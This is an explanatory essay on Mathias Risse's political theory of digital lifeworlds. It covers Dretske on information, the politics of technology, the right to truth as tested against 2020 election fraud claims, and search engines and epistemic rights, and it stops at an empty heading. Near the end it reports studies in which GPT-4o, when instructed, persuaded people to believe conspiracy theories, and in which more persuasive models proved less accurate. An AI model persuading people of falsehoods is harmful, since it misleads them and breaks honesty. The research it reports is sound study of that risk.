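# Mathias Risse on digital lifeworlds and truth

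## What Risse means by a digital lifeworld

A digital lifeworld is the everyday world of people whose experiences, activities and relationships take place through electronic devices and numerically coded information. The term is central to the work of Mathias Risse, who holds a chair in human rights, global affairs and philosophy at Harvard University. He used it in the titles of two papers in 2021, one on deepfakes (with Catherine Kerner) and one on human rights, and developed it at length in the book *Political Theory of the Digital Age* (2023).

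### Where the word comes from

"Lifeworld" translates Edmund Husserl's German term *Lebenswelt*. Husserl founded phenomenology, the philosophical movement that describes how things appear to people in conscious experience and sets aside what causes them to appear that way. In the 1930s he argued that the mathematical sciences had grown out of an ordinary world of colours, tools and neighbours, and that scientists had begun to mistake their formulas for that world. Risse uses the term in a plainer sense, to mean the immediate impressions, activities and relationships that make up the world as one person experiences it, and as people in shared contexts experience it together. He credits the phrase "digital lifeworld" to *Future Politics*, a 2018 book by the British barrister and writer Jamie Susskind.

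Readers of German social theory will probably think first of Jürgen Habermas, though Risse does not name him as a source when defining the term. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), Habermas used "lifeworld" for the shared background of meanings and norms that people draw on to reach an understanding by talking. He contrasted it with the "system" of markets and bureaucracies, where money and administrative power coordinate what people do without anyone having to agree. Colonisation occurs when money and power take over matters that people can only settle properly by talking, for example when a funding formula decides what a teacher does with a class. One could easily describe a social media platform this way, since a company arranges conversations between friends to sell advertising.

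Risse takes a different approach. In the chapter on democracy, he cites Habermas in footnotes for a classic study of how the public sphere emerged and for a model that separates formal decisions in parliaments and courts from informal public debate. Elizabeth Folan O'Connor explains in a review that the public sphere's new transformation in the digital age later prompted Habermas to return to the subject in a short book. Risse's "digital lifeworld" is a neutral description, unlike Habermas's "colonisation", which implies criticism because it means damage to the lifeworld. Anyone who wants to criticise a digital lifeworld therefore has to find a standard elsewhere.

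### From analog to digital

According to Risse, lifeworlds were fully analog until the 1940s. An analog device represents one quantity by another that varies along with it, as the moving hands of a clock represent time. A digital device works with a limited number of separate levels, usually two, and codes everything as numbers. This makes storage and transmission reliable. If a wire carries either 0 or 5 volts and interference turns a 5 into 4.8, the receiver rounds it back to 5. An analog receiver cannot tell a damaged 5 from a genuine 4.8, which is why each successive copy of a cassette tape sounds slightly worse. Risse warns against equating "digital" with "electronic", since many electronic devices contain both analog and digital circuits. The phrase "digital lifeworld" refers to the growing importance of digital devices in people's lives and does not imply that everything analog has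 gone.

Following Susskind again, Risse lists five features of today's digital lifeworlds. They are pervasive because more and more devices, even thermostats, work while connected to the internet. They are connective because people far apart can interact almost instantly, as when a grandmother in Manila watches a birthday party in Toronto. They are sensitive because sensors track ever more of what happens, as when a phone counts its owner's steps. Machines are also constitutive of these lifeworlds, meaning that they are essential to people's reality rather than optional. Someone whose employer posts shifts in an app and whose bank has closed its last branch cannot stop using a phone and live as before. Finally, digital lifeworlds are immersive because augmented and virtual reality supplement the physical surroundings, as when a phone shows the way by displaying arrows over its camera's view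 of the street.

Four of these features describe equipment and what it can do, and a statistician could measure their spread. The claim that machines are constitutive matters more philosophically. If it were false, people could treat digital devices as tools and politics as something they settle among themselves before using those tools. The claim also holds for some people more than others. The Amish, with whom Risse opens the second chapter, keep their houses off the electric grid and limit the use of phones. Their example shows that a life with few such machines is still possible, at least for a community that decides together about each new technology.

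Risse sets this in a much longer history that he borrows from the physicist Max Tegmark. Tegmark treats life as a process that keeps its complexity by replicating, with matter as its hardware and information as its software. In Life 1.0, both hardware and software evolve, and neither can be designed. A bacterium, for example, learns nothing beyond what its DNA contains. Human beings belong to Life 2.0. Their bodies still evolve, but they acquire languages and skills after birth and can pass on what they learn. Human DNA has changed little in several thousand years, while the information people share has grown enormously. Life 3.0 would design its own body as well.

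Digital lifeworlds belong to Life 2.0 and might be its last stage. If Life 3.0 ever comes, Risse expects it to emerge from them, barring a catastrophic collapse. But Risse argues in *Introduction* (2023), the book's opening chapter, that they need scrutiny "even if there will never be a Life 3.0". Writing in 2022, Risse thought engineers were nowhere near an intelligence explosion, in which machines build ever smarter machines, but added that a few breakthroughs could change this quickly. The warning about breakthroughs has held up better than the assessment of how close engineers were.

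### Data, information and knowledge

The word "data" comes from the Latin for "given". Mathematicians and theologians brought it into English in the early eighteenth century as a name for premises that nobody in the discussion questioned. By the end of that century it meant the results of an inquiry, and in the twentieth it came to mean the quantities or symbols on which computers operate. Risse uses "information" to mean data arranged to convey meaning. For example, the figure 38.9 is a datum, and it becomes part of a piece of information when someone reports that a child's temperature at eight o'clock was 38.9 degrees. Risse draws on the media historian John Durham Peters to argue that there was more information than one person could grasp well before computers. Peters writes that "the state became a knower" between the middle of the eighteenth century and the middle of the nineteenth,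 when governments began to collect statistics on a scale that no single person could survey.

Whether a state or a machine can literally know anything depends on what knowledge is. Philosophers since Plato have mostly treated knowledge as true belief plus something else. Someone who says "it is noon" all day will be right once without knowing that it is noon. The usual candidate for the addition is justification, but a justified true belief sometimes still isn't knowledge. In an example Risse uses, a thirsty traveller mistakes a mirage for water, walks to the spot and finds water under a rock. The traveller had a reason for the belief, but it was true only by luck.

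The American philosopher Fred Dretske proposed a way round the problem in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), and Risse adopts it. Dretske defined information by means of probability. Let *r* be a signal and *k* the background knowledge of whoever receives it. The signal carries the information that *s* is *F* when both of these hold:

P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1

P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1

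It is certain that *s* is *F* given the signal and the background, but not given the background alone. A person knows that *s* is *F* when the information that *s* is *F* causes or sustains their belief that it is.

Two smoke alarms show how this works. Suppose smoke fills a house on one night in a thousand, and both alarms always sound when it does. The first alarm never sounds at any other time. When it goes off, the probability of smoke rises from 0.001 to 1, so the sound carries the information that there is smoke, and a sleeper who wakes and believes it for that reason knows it. The second alarm also goes off on one smokeless night in a thousand, because of steam from the shower. Over a million nights it gives 1,000 true alarms and 999 false ones, so the probability of smoke, given the sound, is about one half. Even when the house is on fire, a sleeper who relies on this alarm alone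 has a true belief but not knowledge. Cutting the false alarms to one smokeless night in a million would raise the probability to about 0.999, which is still not 1. Neither alarm gives someone already standing in the smoke the information that there is smoke, because the probability of smoke, given what that person already knows, is 1 before the alarm sounds.

On Dretske's account, a mirage doesn't carry the information that there is water, because a shimmer on the horizon is compatible with dry sand. A false story, even in a million copies, contains no information that the event in it took place, since nothing can be both certain and untrue.

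Dretske defended the demand for certainty against the objection that it is absurdly strict because any real alarm can fail. He replied that the probabilities depend on which possibilities are live in the circumstances, so a sleeper need not first rule out a prankster who has tampered with the alarm. He also opposed a lower standard because messages travel in chains. If a probability of 0.95 were enough, and ten people each passed on a report with that reliability, the chance that it reached the end without an error would be only about 0.6, although every link had met the standard. This argument has some force for forwarded posts. The weakness in Dretske's defence is that a great deal depends on which possibilities count as live, and the formula does not specify this.

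Dretske's definition of knowledge doesn't require a knower to give reasons. He wanted it to allow for knowledge in frogs, rats, apes and pet dogs, and a dog that smells smoke and backs away from the kitchen door may well know that something is burning. Risse concludes that AI systems could be knowers too. He moves a little too quickly here, because Dretske's definition of knowledge requires belief, even though his definition of information doesn't mention minds. A smoke alarm, for example, carries information but knows nothing. Risse rightly points out that a bureaucracy can hold and process information without believing anything, but this shows only that bureaucracies have information. To count an AI system as a knower on Dretske's terms, one would have to find a state in it that plays the role of a belief (by guiding what the system does next, for instance) and show that information produced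 that state. This step is easiest for functionalists, who define a mental state by its role rather than its material. Risse treats the question of machine minds as open.

Risse also draws on Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information who describes people, other living things and artefacts as "inforgs", informational organisms that share a global environment called the infosphere. For Risse, the infosphere is the lifeworld as an outside observer would describe it, rather than as it is experienced from within.

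### Three senses in which technology is political

Risse calls something political if it bears on how institutions, practices or actions create a lasting arrangement of power. The book's second chapter distinguishes three senses in which technology is political. Risse takes all three from the Marxist tradition, then makes them less dependent on it.

In the foundational sense, technology shapes how power operates across a whole society. Karl Marx held that the tools, materials and skills available for production explain who owns what and who works for whom, and that these economic relations explain law, government and the prevailing ideas. He associated the hand-mill with the feudal lord and the steam-mill with the industrial capitalist. Risse suspects that the theory overstates the role of production and keeps a more modest version, in which any form of government depends on physical things.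 The Athenians chose citizens for councils and juries with the *kleroterion*, a slotted stone slab for drawing lots, and timed speeches with a water clock. In the United States, party leaders once printed the ballots themselves. Massachusetts passed the first statewide law for secret, government-printed ballots in 1888, and as such laws spread, it became harder for politicians to buy votes and for people who could not read to vote.

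The enframing sense concerns culture as a whole. Martin Heidegger used the word *Gestell*, or enframing, for an outlook in which people see everything as a resource. In his example, a hydroelectric plant turns the Rhine into a supplier of power, whereas the old wooden bridge had left it a river. Herbert Marcuse, a Marxist who had studied under Heidegger, applied the idea to consumer society, where people recognise themselves in their cars and kitchen equipment and lose the ability to imagine a different order. On this view, technology limits what people think to demand, mostly without their noticing. Risse admits that theories this broad are hard to assess and treats them as warnings.

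Technology is political in the interactive sense when it shapes relations among people. The critical theorist Andrew Feenberg discusses machinery that unskilled workers can operate. Once a factory owner installs it, skilled workers lose bargaining power, and the resulting alienation could outlast a change of ownership. Risse takes another example from Judith Wajcman. After the invention of the obstetrical forceps, surgeons in Europe increasingly took over births from midwives, and women did not traditionally practise surgery. Such claims are easier to check than Heidegger's or Marcuse's because a historian can examine one device at a time.

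Risse himself starts from the work of John Rawls. Rawls asked how free and equal citizens should share out rights and goods, and how people with lasting differences in worldview can justify basic political decisions to one another, which he called public reason. Feenberg complains that Rawls treated the technical sphere as a neutral background. Risse accepts the complaint and adds that Rawls's tradition has neglected citizens both as people who know things and as people others know things about. He draws on Marx and the phenomenologists to fill the gap on technology, and largely on Michel Foucault, who studied how power shapes what counts as knowledge, to fill the gap on knowledge. Risse still builds on Rawls rather than Marx because Marxists expect a revolution to end society's basic conflict, whereas he thinks disagreement about religion and the good life will not end and citizens need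 fair terms for living with it.

Giuseppe de Ruvo, who reviewed the book in Italian, admires this mixture of traditions but worries about its consistency. Rawls's view of the free market is opposed to those of Marx, Marcuse and Foucault, so a reader who looks to all of them for guidance may end up confused about what should be done. De Ruvo thinks Risse handles the economic governance of platforms less effectively than his other topics. Rawls is closer to the other three than de Ruvo's criticism suggests, because he rejected both laissez-faire capitalism and the capitalist welfare state, and thought that justice required either democratic socialism or very widely spread private property. Still, the agreement that technology is political does little to help someone decide whether to tax a platform, break it up or take it into public ownership.

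### Whether "lifeworld" does any work

Much of this argument would survive if Risse had written "digital society" throughout. The two senses of the political that he takes from Marx and Feenberg don't depend on phenomenology. Dretske's kind of information exists whether or not anyone experiences it, so it fits oddly with a term that was about experience. Husserl's lifeworld was also the ordinary world underlying mathematical science, whereas a world built around numerically coded information contains mathematics from the start. A strict follower of Husserl could object that "digital lifeworld" combines what the older word kept apart. The best reply is probably that engineers have already combined them, and philosophers need a name for the result.

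The term "lifeworld" is more useful as a guide to what to examine. Linda Eggert (2025), in a review of *Political Theory of the Digital Age*, takes the book's deeper concern to be the ambitions of political philosophy itself. She describes a world in which algorithms determine what people read, whom they date and how much of reality they see. That last effect is hard to describe in terms of institutions. Two neighbours can live under the same laws and use the same platform, yet see quite different news there and each assume it shows what is going on. "Digital society" covers what the neighbours share, while "lifeworld" also covers the difference in what they see and the fact that neither notices it.

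De Ruvo picks out two ideas in the book that fit this reading, though without examining the term as a concept. One is that technology mediates human activity, including the way people find meaning in it. The other is that people produce data by living together, so data do not come from some ethereal infosphere. Risse comes closest to the phenomenological sense in the tenth chapter, which draws on Don Ihde's *Technology and the Lifeworld*. Unlike a list of five features, Ihde's distinctions describe how people experience technology. He distinguished perceiving the world through a device, as with glasses, from reading the world off a device, as with a thermometer, and both from dealing with a device as though it were someone else.

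None of this provides a standard for judging a digital lifeworld. For Risse, that standard has to come from Rawls and from an account of rights. If one of the two neighbours sees mostly false stories, the concept helps explain why they seem true, but it doesn't establish whether anyone has wronged that neighbour.

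## False claims about the 2020 US election and the right to truth

A neighbour who sees mostly false stories has a complaint only if someone owed them the truth. In *Truth Will Not Set You Free*, the fourth chapter of the book, Risse (2023) asks whether people have a right to the truth. His main example is Donald Trump's repeated false claim that he lost the 2020 presidential election because of fraud, which Risse calls the Big Lie. He notes that other examples would be easy to find elsewhere on the political spectrum.

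Some limited rights to truth are familiar. If a military government abducts someone, the family can demand to know who was involved. A patient is entitled to certain facts before agreeing to surgery. In both cases, someone has a duty to whoever holds the right. Risse asks whether there is also a comprehensive right, an entitlement to an environment in which truth prevails, so that people could insist on truthfulness by default and any exception would need a justification. His term "untruth" covers exaggerations, omissions and misleading hints as well as fabrications. He first presents the case for a comprehensive right, but concludes that there isn't one.

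### How repetition makes a claim believable

In a speech in Florida in July 2021, Trump remarked that if you say something often enough, people will "start to believe you". Risse takes this as an admission that repetition was his method. Cato the Elder also used repetition in ancient Rome, ending his speeches with a call to destroy Carthage. Digital media have made the method easier to use, since copying a message takes almost no effort and AI tools can aim it at the people most likely to accept it.

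People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read statements whose truth they probably don't know, and later rate those statements mixed with new ones. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for small studies' tendency to report large effects, they found that people rated repeated statements 0.37 standard deviations higher. If ratings follow a bell curve, that moves an average statement from the 50th percentile to about the 64th. The effect persists when researchers pay participants to be accurate, but it is unreliable for extremely implausible statements and for headlines phrased as questions. Outside the laboratory, Pillai and colleagues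 (2023), in *All the President's Lies*, found that public misperceptions correlated with how often Trump had repeated a falsehood, though this doesn't establish that repetition caused the beliefs.

Repetition also creates an impression of agreement. Risse borrows from the political theorists Russell Muirhead and Nancy Rosenblum, who contrast older conspiracy theorists, who piled up supposed evidence, with newer ones, who offer little beyond the remark that a lot of people are saying it. Sometimes that remark is a good reason to believe something. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet worked out when, in what is now known as his jury theorem. Suppose each of three people is right about a yes-or-no question with probability 0.6, and each judges independently. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

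0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

If 101 people judge independently and each is right with a probability of 0.6, the majority is right with a probability of about 0.98. If they all copy one source that is right with a probability of 0.6, the majority's probability of being right stays at 0.6. If they split about evenly among three independent outlets with that same reliability and believe whatever their outlet reports, the probability is 0.648, the same as for three independent people. Reliability matters as much as independence. When each person is right with a probability of only 0.4, a majority of 101 independent judges is right about 2% of the time.

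*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, a paper with a formal model of repetition, treats believing repeated statements as a rational adaptation that improves accuracy when a source is credible but sometimes leads to mistakes. If a friend checks a train timetable twice and reports the same time, the second report is evidence, because the friend probably would not misread it the same way twice. The habit fails when a speaker repeats a claim as a strategy, because the speaker has not checked it again.

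In *Mail-In Voter Fraud*, Benkler, Tilton and colleagues (2020) analysed more than 55,000 online news stories, five million tweets and 75,000 posts on public Facebook pages. They found that political elites drove the campaign against postal voting and that it spread mainly through mass media, with social media playing a secondary part. Trump's campaign staff and the Republican National Committee repeatedly pushed the same message at the same time. Trump also exploited the habits of professional journalists, who report whatever a president says, look for dramatic headlines and avoid appearing to take sides. The study came out a month before the vote, so it explains how Trump's side laid the groundwork for the later claim that the election was stolen.

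Risse accepts the finding but replies that social media still echoed what the mass media had spread. He argues that the case for a right rests on the potential of digital lifeworlds for this kind of repetition, whether or not things go wrong at a particular time and place. This is a weak basis for a right, since a mere potential for harm would usually justify watchfulness rather than a right. The finding also affects the remedy. Benkler and colleagues put less hope in fact-checking on Facebook than in tougher editing at news agencies and television networks. Editors have reason to be blunt, since Ye and colleagues report that labelling a story "false" eliminated the illusory truth effect, while labelling it "disputed" did little to weaken it.

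### How repetition forms a person

Risse thinks the damage extends beyond mistaken beliefs, and he uses Søren Kierkegaard's book *Repetition* to explain why. For Kierkegaard, people preserve continuity in their lives by taking up the same things again in new circumstances, as when someone moves to another city and keeps up the family's Friday dinners. Risse combines this with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between an experiencing self, which knows only the present, and a remembering self, which links events into a story. The remembering self can recognise itself only by its habits, likes and dislikes, so if much of what a person repeats is false, falsehood becomes part of that person's identity.

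Risse partly notices a difficulty here. He says that endlessly repeating a video game doesn't form a self in Kierkegaard's sense, because the repetition is always the same and connects to no new context. Seeing a post forty times in a feed seems similar. The argument works better for what people do with the claim afterwards. Someone who has defended it at Sunday lunch, at a rally and at a county meeting has repeated it in Kierkegaard's sense, and would have to give up more than an opinion to drop it.

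### Why people live with untruth

The case against a comprehensive right to truth starts from Friedrich Nietzsche's distinction between a will to truth and a will to value. The first is the drive to understand the world as it is, and the second is the drive to decide what matters and find one's place in that world. The two rarely conflict when people are looking for water or the shortest way home, but they often do when someone asks why life has gone badly, since the true answer may be unflattering or offer no comfort.

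On Nietzsche's account, Christianity held the two wills together for centuries by placing the highest truth in a world beyond experience and giving every person a place in God's creation. But Christianity also demanded truthfulness, which eventually led more and more people to doubt its doctrines. Scientifically minded people then replaced priests as preachers of self-denial, but they had little to offer anyone who found no personal meaning in research. Risse concludes that most people care little about truth beyond everyday matters, and that intellectuals shouldn't condemn them for it.

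Risse finds the same pattern in the stories people tell about their own lives, which link real events in ways the facts don't support, and in founding myths, which help citizens feel connected to a distant government. He interprets Trump's appeal in the same way. Many Americans, especially in rural areas, saw the Democratic Party and the professional class as an elite that didn't care about them. The story of a stolen election cast them as people whom this elite had cheated and gave them a part in the fight. Risse cites a July 2021 report that more than 60% of Republican voters agreed that "Trump really won".

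The decisive step in Risse's argument against a comprehensive right to truth concerns comprehensive doctrines, such as the major religions and some secular worldviews. These doctrines contradict one another, so at most one can be wholly true, yet many have guided and comforted people for centuries. Something other than truth must therefore explain why most of them last. A comprehensive right to truth would let citizens demand that their neighbours' doctrines pass a test of truth, even though citizens disagree about what the test should be. Risse expects the result to resemble the wars of religion.

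Nobody can waive the right to truth alone as Risse defines it, because it concerns an environment that people share. People can usually waive other rights. A patient may ask a doctor not to reveal a prognosis, and believers who prefer their story could apparently waive a right to truth in the same way. This objection has more force against Risse's pessimism about rights in general. A right held only against officials who lie about public business would not affect churches.

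Risse raises another objection, that people's need for stories might justify nothing. He answers that a need has some moral weight if people must satisfy it to live a flourishing life, or to survive at all, and if living such a life matters morally. This is reasonable, but people can need some story without needing a false one about the 2020 election, and their need doesn't entitle a politician to supply it. Risse seems to agree, since he expects citizens to see past their own stories when the survival of democracy is at stake, though he concedes that this is "a tall order".

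### What citizens can call true

Public reason reflects this limited role for truth, since citizens who use it to settle constitutional questions leave aside whether anyone's religion is true. Rawls went further and wrote that his political conception of justice "does without the concept of truth". The philosopher Joshua Cohen thought this impossible, because anyone who asserts, believes or argues already relies on the concept. He proposed a "political conception of truth", a short list of commonplaces that citizens can share: a true belief presents things as they are, belief aims at truth, a justified belief may still be false, and truth is valuable. Risse follows Cohen's conception, which leaves out any theory of what truth consists in.

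Others doubt that public reason needs Cohen's addition. Robichaud, in a review of *Truth and Democracy*, objects that people can use the concept of truth without ever discussing it, as when a county clerk announces a tally without holding any view about truth. Weithman (2025), in *Public Deliberation, Public Reason, and Concern for Truth*, argues that Cohen misread Rawls. On his reading, Rawls declined to present his own theory of justice as true so that people who think moral principles are neither true nor false could still accept it. Rawls did not mean to keep facts out of politics, and he wrote of how institutions work that "here the concept of truth applies". This dispute matters little for the election, since all three philosophers leave citizens free to assert that a count was correct.

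Risse separates truth in a mundane sense from truth in a metaphysical sense. It is true in the mundane sense that Joe Biden received more votes than Trump in Georgia, and officials can check this by recounting the ballots. What ultimately makes the statement true, and whether reality exists independently of minds, are metaphysical questions that citizens can set aside.

Digital media have changed how fast claims travel and how often people meet them, but Risse does not say that truth itself has changed. It is true in every lifeworld that Biden won the 2020 election, including those where nobody believes it. In the fifth chapter, Risse draws on Foucault, and discusses Thomas Kuhn, on how societies organise knowledge. He denies that their work commits anyone to relativism, the view that statements are true only relative to some framework.

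### Which speakers the law could reach

Risse allows for limited rights to truth, but in the case of elections he prefers to call truthfulness in the public sphere a value that the state must protect. A false story about an election harms an institution that all citizens share, whereas a family that wants to know what happened to a missing son has a claim of its own. It would also be hard to specify what counts as violating an individual right to truth about elections. The state should still ensure that citizens get truthful reports of election results, have access to historical and social facts, and receive enough education to use them.

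Risse also wants legal mechanisms to punish anyone who uses a prominent position to spread systematic falsehoods about election results. He writes that US law should be able to sanction Trump for repeating the fraud claim, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to pursue everyone who repeats it.

The difference is reach, because only someone with a very large audience can incite people on that scale. A test based on sincerity would draw the line elsewhere. Bernstein and Gomila (2025), in *The Truth in Social Media*, follow the philosopher Bernard Williams in treating truthfulness as a combination of sincerity and accuracy. The electrician may be sincere but inaccurate, and so may a president who has come to believe his own story. Risse's criterion doesn't require judging what a speaker believes. However, he gives no threshold for audience size, so a radio host with 200,000 listeners could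 not know whether the law applied.

Individual rights have done more to counter these false claims than Risse's argument suggests. In 2023 Fox News agreed to pay $787.5 million to Dominion Voting Systems, a voting machine maker that had sued over false claims that its machines rigged the election. Dominion could sue for defamation because the claims named it. When a speaker says only that "they" stole the election, nobody can sue, and Risse's shared value fills that gap.

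American free-speech law makes the gap hard to close. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals, and a plurality of the justices rejected the idea that a statement loses constitutional protection merely because it is false. In 2016 a federal appeals court struck down Ohio's ban on false statements about candidates. A law against false claims about election results would serve a more important purpose than the medals law, but it would also restrict political speech, which the courts protect most strongly. Enforcement is also a worry because Trump returned to the presidency in 2025, and the officials who enforced such a law would answer to a man who says he won the 2020 election, although the counts showed that he lost.

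Wales is trying a version of this idea. The *Senedd Cymru (Member Accountability and Elections) Act 2026* requires ministers to prohibit false or misleading statements of fact made before or during an election to affect whether a candidate wins, according to Law Wales's guide to the Act. The Caerphilly Observer reported that the ban would not be ready for the May 2026 election and that the later rules could include a new criminal offence. Unlike Risse's proposal, the ban may not cover a defeated candidate who falsely claims fraud after the count, but it also isn't limited to prominent speakers.

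### Whether facts can compete with the story

If the will to value outweighs the will to truth as much as Risse thinks, correcting the fraud claim should have little effect. For some years, the evidence supported this prediction. Fact-checks of Trump's claims failed to raise Republicans' confidence in elections, and debunking particular rumours about a 2022 race in Arizona did not change broader beliefs about fraud.

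*Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from a more demanding experiment. Just before the 2024 election, the researchers randomly assigned 871 conservative Republicans to one of two courses. One had about 24 modules on election security and fraud claims from both parties, with an AI tutor to explain them. The other covered the three branches of government. The researchers rewarded participants for learning the facts and made clear that there was no reward for changing their minds. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief in the integrity of the 2020 election was about 11 points higher after the election course than after the other course, and about 15 points higher among those who had started out sceptical. The effect was still present two weeks later.

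Conversations with AI have changed the same belief much less. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues had chatbots argue with Republicans who endorsed fraud claims, using facts that addressed each person's own reasons. In their second study, participants who had argued with a chatbot about cats and dogs put the likelihood that fraud had changed the 2020 result at about 67 out of 100. Those who had discussed their fraud claim put it about 3 points lower, so most presumably still believed it. Participants also put it about 3 points lower when the chatbot contradicted them under instructions to use no facts, although their confidence in their own specific claim did not fall. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reviews earlier work on conspiracy theories, in which the effect disappeared when the chatbot offered no counterevidence. It is less clear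 that facts caused the change in beliefs about the election.

These results count against the strongest reading of Nietzsche, on which people stop caring whether a story is true once it satisfies them. Risse could reply that beliefs about ballots are mundane, and that no experiment has shown that a 24-module course can persuade people to give up their religion. He could fairly add that few voters will take a course on election security unless someone pays them. Still, the course is a good argument for the education part of his proposal, which requires no change in free-speech law.

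People can respond to facts without being able to tell them from falsehoods. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones. The model was about as effective at raising belief in the theory when instructed to do so as it was at lowering it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. People apparently want reasons, but false reasons often persuade them.

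Risse holds that protecting truthfulness should include limits on what people may do with AI. One such limit has worked in a test. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, its ability to spread conspiracy beliefs fell sharply. A company could build that instruction into a chatbot without judging what any citizen says, but a campaign running its own model could leave it out.

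## Search engines, data collection and people as knowers and known

When people look for information, they often start with a search engine, and each search also gives a company information about them. Suppose a bus driver notices that her left hand shakes when it rests on the table. She types "hand tremor causes" into Google, clicks on the third result and reads about caffeine, anxiety and Parkinson's disease. In *Knowing and Being Known* (2023), the fifth chapter of the book, Risse provides a vocabulary for both what the driver learns and what others learn about her.

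### How power affects what people know

Francis Bacon, the English statesman and philosopher who wrote that knowledge is power, thought of knowledge as acquaintance with facts that exist apart from politics. People can learn the right methods for finding these facts, and a ruler can then use what they find. On this view, a tremor has causes, doctors have discovered some of them, and Google passes their findings on to the driver much as a librarian would.

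Michel Foucault thought that power influences what passes for knowledge from the start. He used the word "episteme" for the structures of thought that fix what people in an era can count as knowledge, mostly without their noticing. Between about 1650 and 1800, for example, European naturalists gave change over time no essential role in their understanding of living things, so a naturalist in 1700 would not have felt the lack of a theory of evolution. Such a theory became possible from about 1800, when naturalists began to treat living things as products of history.

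Foucault also described how modern states came to rely less on violence, which he called sovereign power, and more on biopower, the management of a population through public health, registration and planning. Biopower needs statistics and experts, so officials produce knowledge as they govern. The cause of a tremor is still a matter of fact, but power affects which diseases researchers study, who may diagnose them and what the driver finds first.

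The philosopher Colin Koopman extended Foucault's account to the present, which he calls the data episteme because people demand and use data in ever more areas of life. He calls the power that goes with it infopower. People exercise this power by demanding data and deciding its format, which covers what to collect and store, what to use it for and whom to share it with. Suppose Google's record of the search has fields for the words, the time, the rough location and the link the driver clicked, but none for whether she was asking on her brother's behalf. Later calculations will then treat the tremor as hers. Nobody has lied to her or forced her to do anything, and she will probably never hear about the decision on which fields to include.

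Ranking decisions matter as well. Risse relies on Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), which found that searches about Black girls often led to pornography. Noble argued that results reflect the values of a search company's advertisers and commercial partners, and that online financial tools steer people of colour towards higher interest rates. Risse reports the pornography finding in the present tense, but Noble's best-known searches date from around 2011, and Google later changed the results. The change supports the argument, since it showed that Google could have ranked the pages differently.

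Risse's main example of state infopower, China's Social Credit System, is now less convincing. He presents it as a vast effort to track the reputations of people and businesses, and imagines a camera that photographs a driver at a traffic light and links her to a database about her whole life. Vincent Brussee's *Social Credit* (2023) describes a much more fragmented system. Courts and ministries keep separate blacklists, much of the work concerns businesses, and there is no national score for each citizen. Some cities have tried their own points schemes. China's police do use cameras on a huge scale, but mostly under other programmes.

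This weakens a contrast that Risse (2021) relies on in *The Fourth Generation of Human Rights*, between a China that has upgraded its system of government for the digital age and democracies that have not. The blacklists still illustrate infopower. A court can stop a debtor who defies a judgment from buying plane tickets, and officials had to decide who belongs on the list, which agencies see it and how a person gets off it.

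### Four roles in one search

Risse calls the driver an epistemic actor, meaning a person or entity that takes part in a communication network as a seeker or revealer of information. Philosophers more often speak of agents, who make choices and could explain their reasons, but Risse has in mind stage actors, who perform a script someone else wrote. The driver did not invent the habit of looking up symptoms online, and she has no say in how Google ranks pages or how long it keeps her query.

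Mark Coeckelbergh (2022) instead uses the word "agency". *Democracy, epistemic agency, and AI* argues that AI endangers democracy because it may reduce citizens' epistemic agency, and with it the political agency that democracy needs. Risse's choice of word raises the question of how much agency people had to lose, since someone who looked up tremors in a family encyclopedia in 1985 was also following a script. But scripts differ in how much freedom they allow, and the encyclopedia's reader saw the same page as every other reader and left no record of opening it. Risse also needs people to be more than performers, because he wants them to help design the data episteme. Foucault's late work allows for this, since it holds that people can refuse or alter the roles society gives them.

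The driver plays four roles during her search. She is an individual epistemic subject because she is trying to learn something and must follow certain standards to succeed, such as trusting a hospital's page over an anonymous forum. She also belongs to a collective epistemic subject, the people who together maintain those standards. Most of them do this passively, by complying with them. When she tells a colleague to "just google it", she passes on a rule about how to find things out.

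The other two roles concern what people can know about her. As an individual epistemic object, she leaves a record that someone could connect to her name. As part of a collective epistemic object, she contributes to patterns that reveal something about people in general, including people who never searched for anything. In 2008, Google began using such patterns in searches to estimate the spread of influenza. At one point in the winter of 2012–13, its estimate of flu-related visits to doctors was about twice the official figure. Companies and governments can therefore act on patterns that fall well short of knowledge by Dretske's standard, and a person they misjudge may have no way to find out.

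### Individual rights and collective justice

Risse defines an epistemic right as an entitlement concerning who may have what information. He uses the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's division of rights into privileges, claims, powers and immunities, and illustrates it with a medical test. If the driver has her tremor examined, she has a privilege to learn the result, since she has no duty to remain ignorant of it. She has a claim against the clinic, which must tell her. She has the power to waive that claim if she would rather not know, and an immunity that prevents the clinic from changing these entitlements on its own. As the person the result is about, she can expect others not to pry, and she has the power to let them see it. Risse says this is normally the case. The qualification is needed for bus drivers, for example, because licensing authorities often require drivers to report illnesses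 that affect their driving.

The collective roles are harder to describe this way. Suppose a company trains a program to detect early tremors with data from smartwatches. People who can't afford a smartwatch hardly appear in the data, so the program works less well for them, even though no particular person has withheld anything from them. Risse treats such cases as matters of epistemic justice, which requires that each person have an appropriate place in how a society conducts inquiry and in what inquiry makes possible. Rights are demands that individuals make on others within an episteme, whereas epistemic justice concerns the design of the episteme itself.

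Risse calls this "an imperfect division of labor" because many wrongs belong on both sides. When a government keeps girls out of school, it violates each girl's right, but a list of the violations would miss the policy behind them. Courts that disbelieve witnesses because of their race wrong those witnesses individually, and textbooks that leave out the same group's history make the prejudice harder to notice. Risse blurs the division further in the seventh chapter, where he proposes rights for the collective roles too. This is sensible, since legislatures and courts need to know who can demand what from whom, and they can't learn that from the claim that "the episteme should be fairer".

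### A fourth generation of human rights

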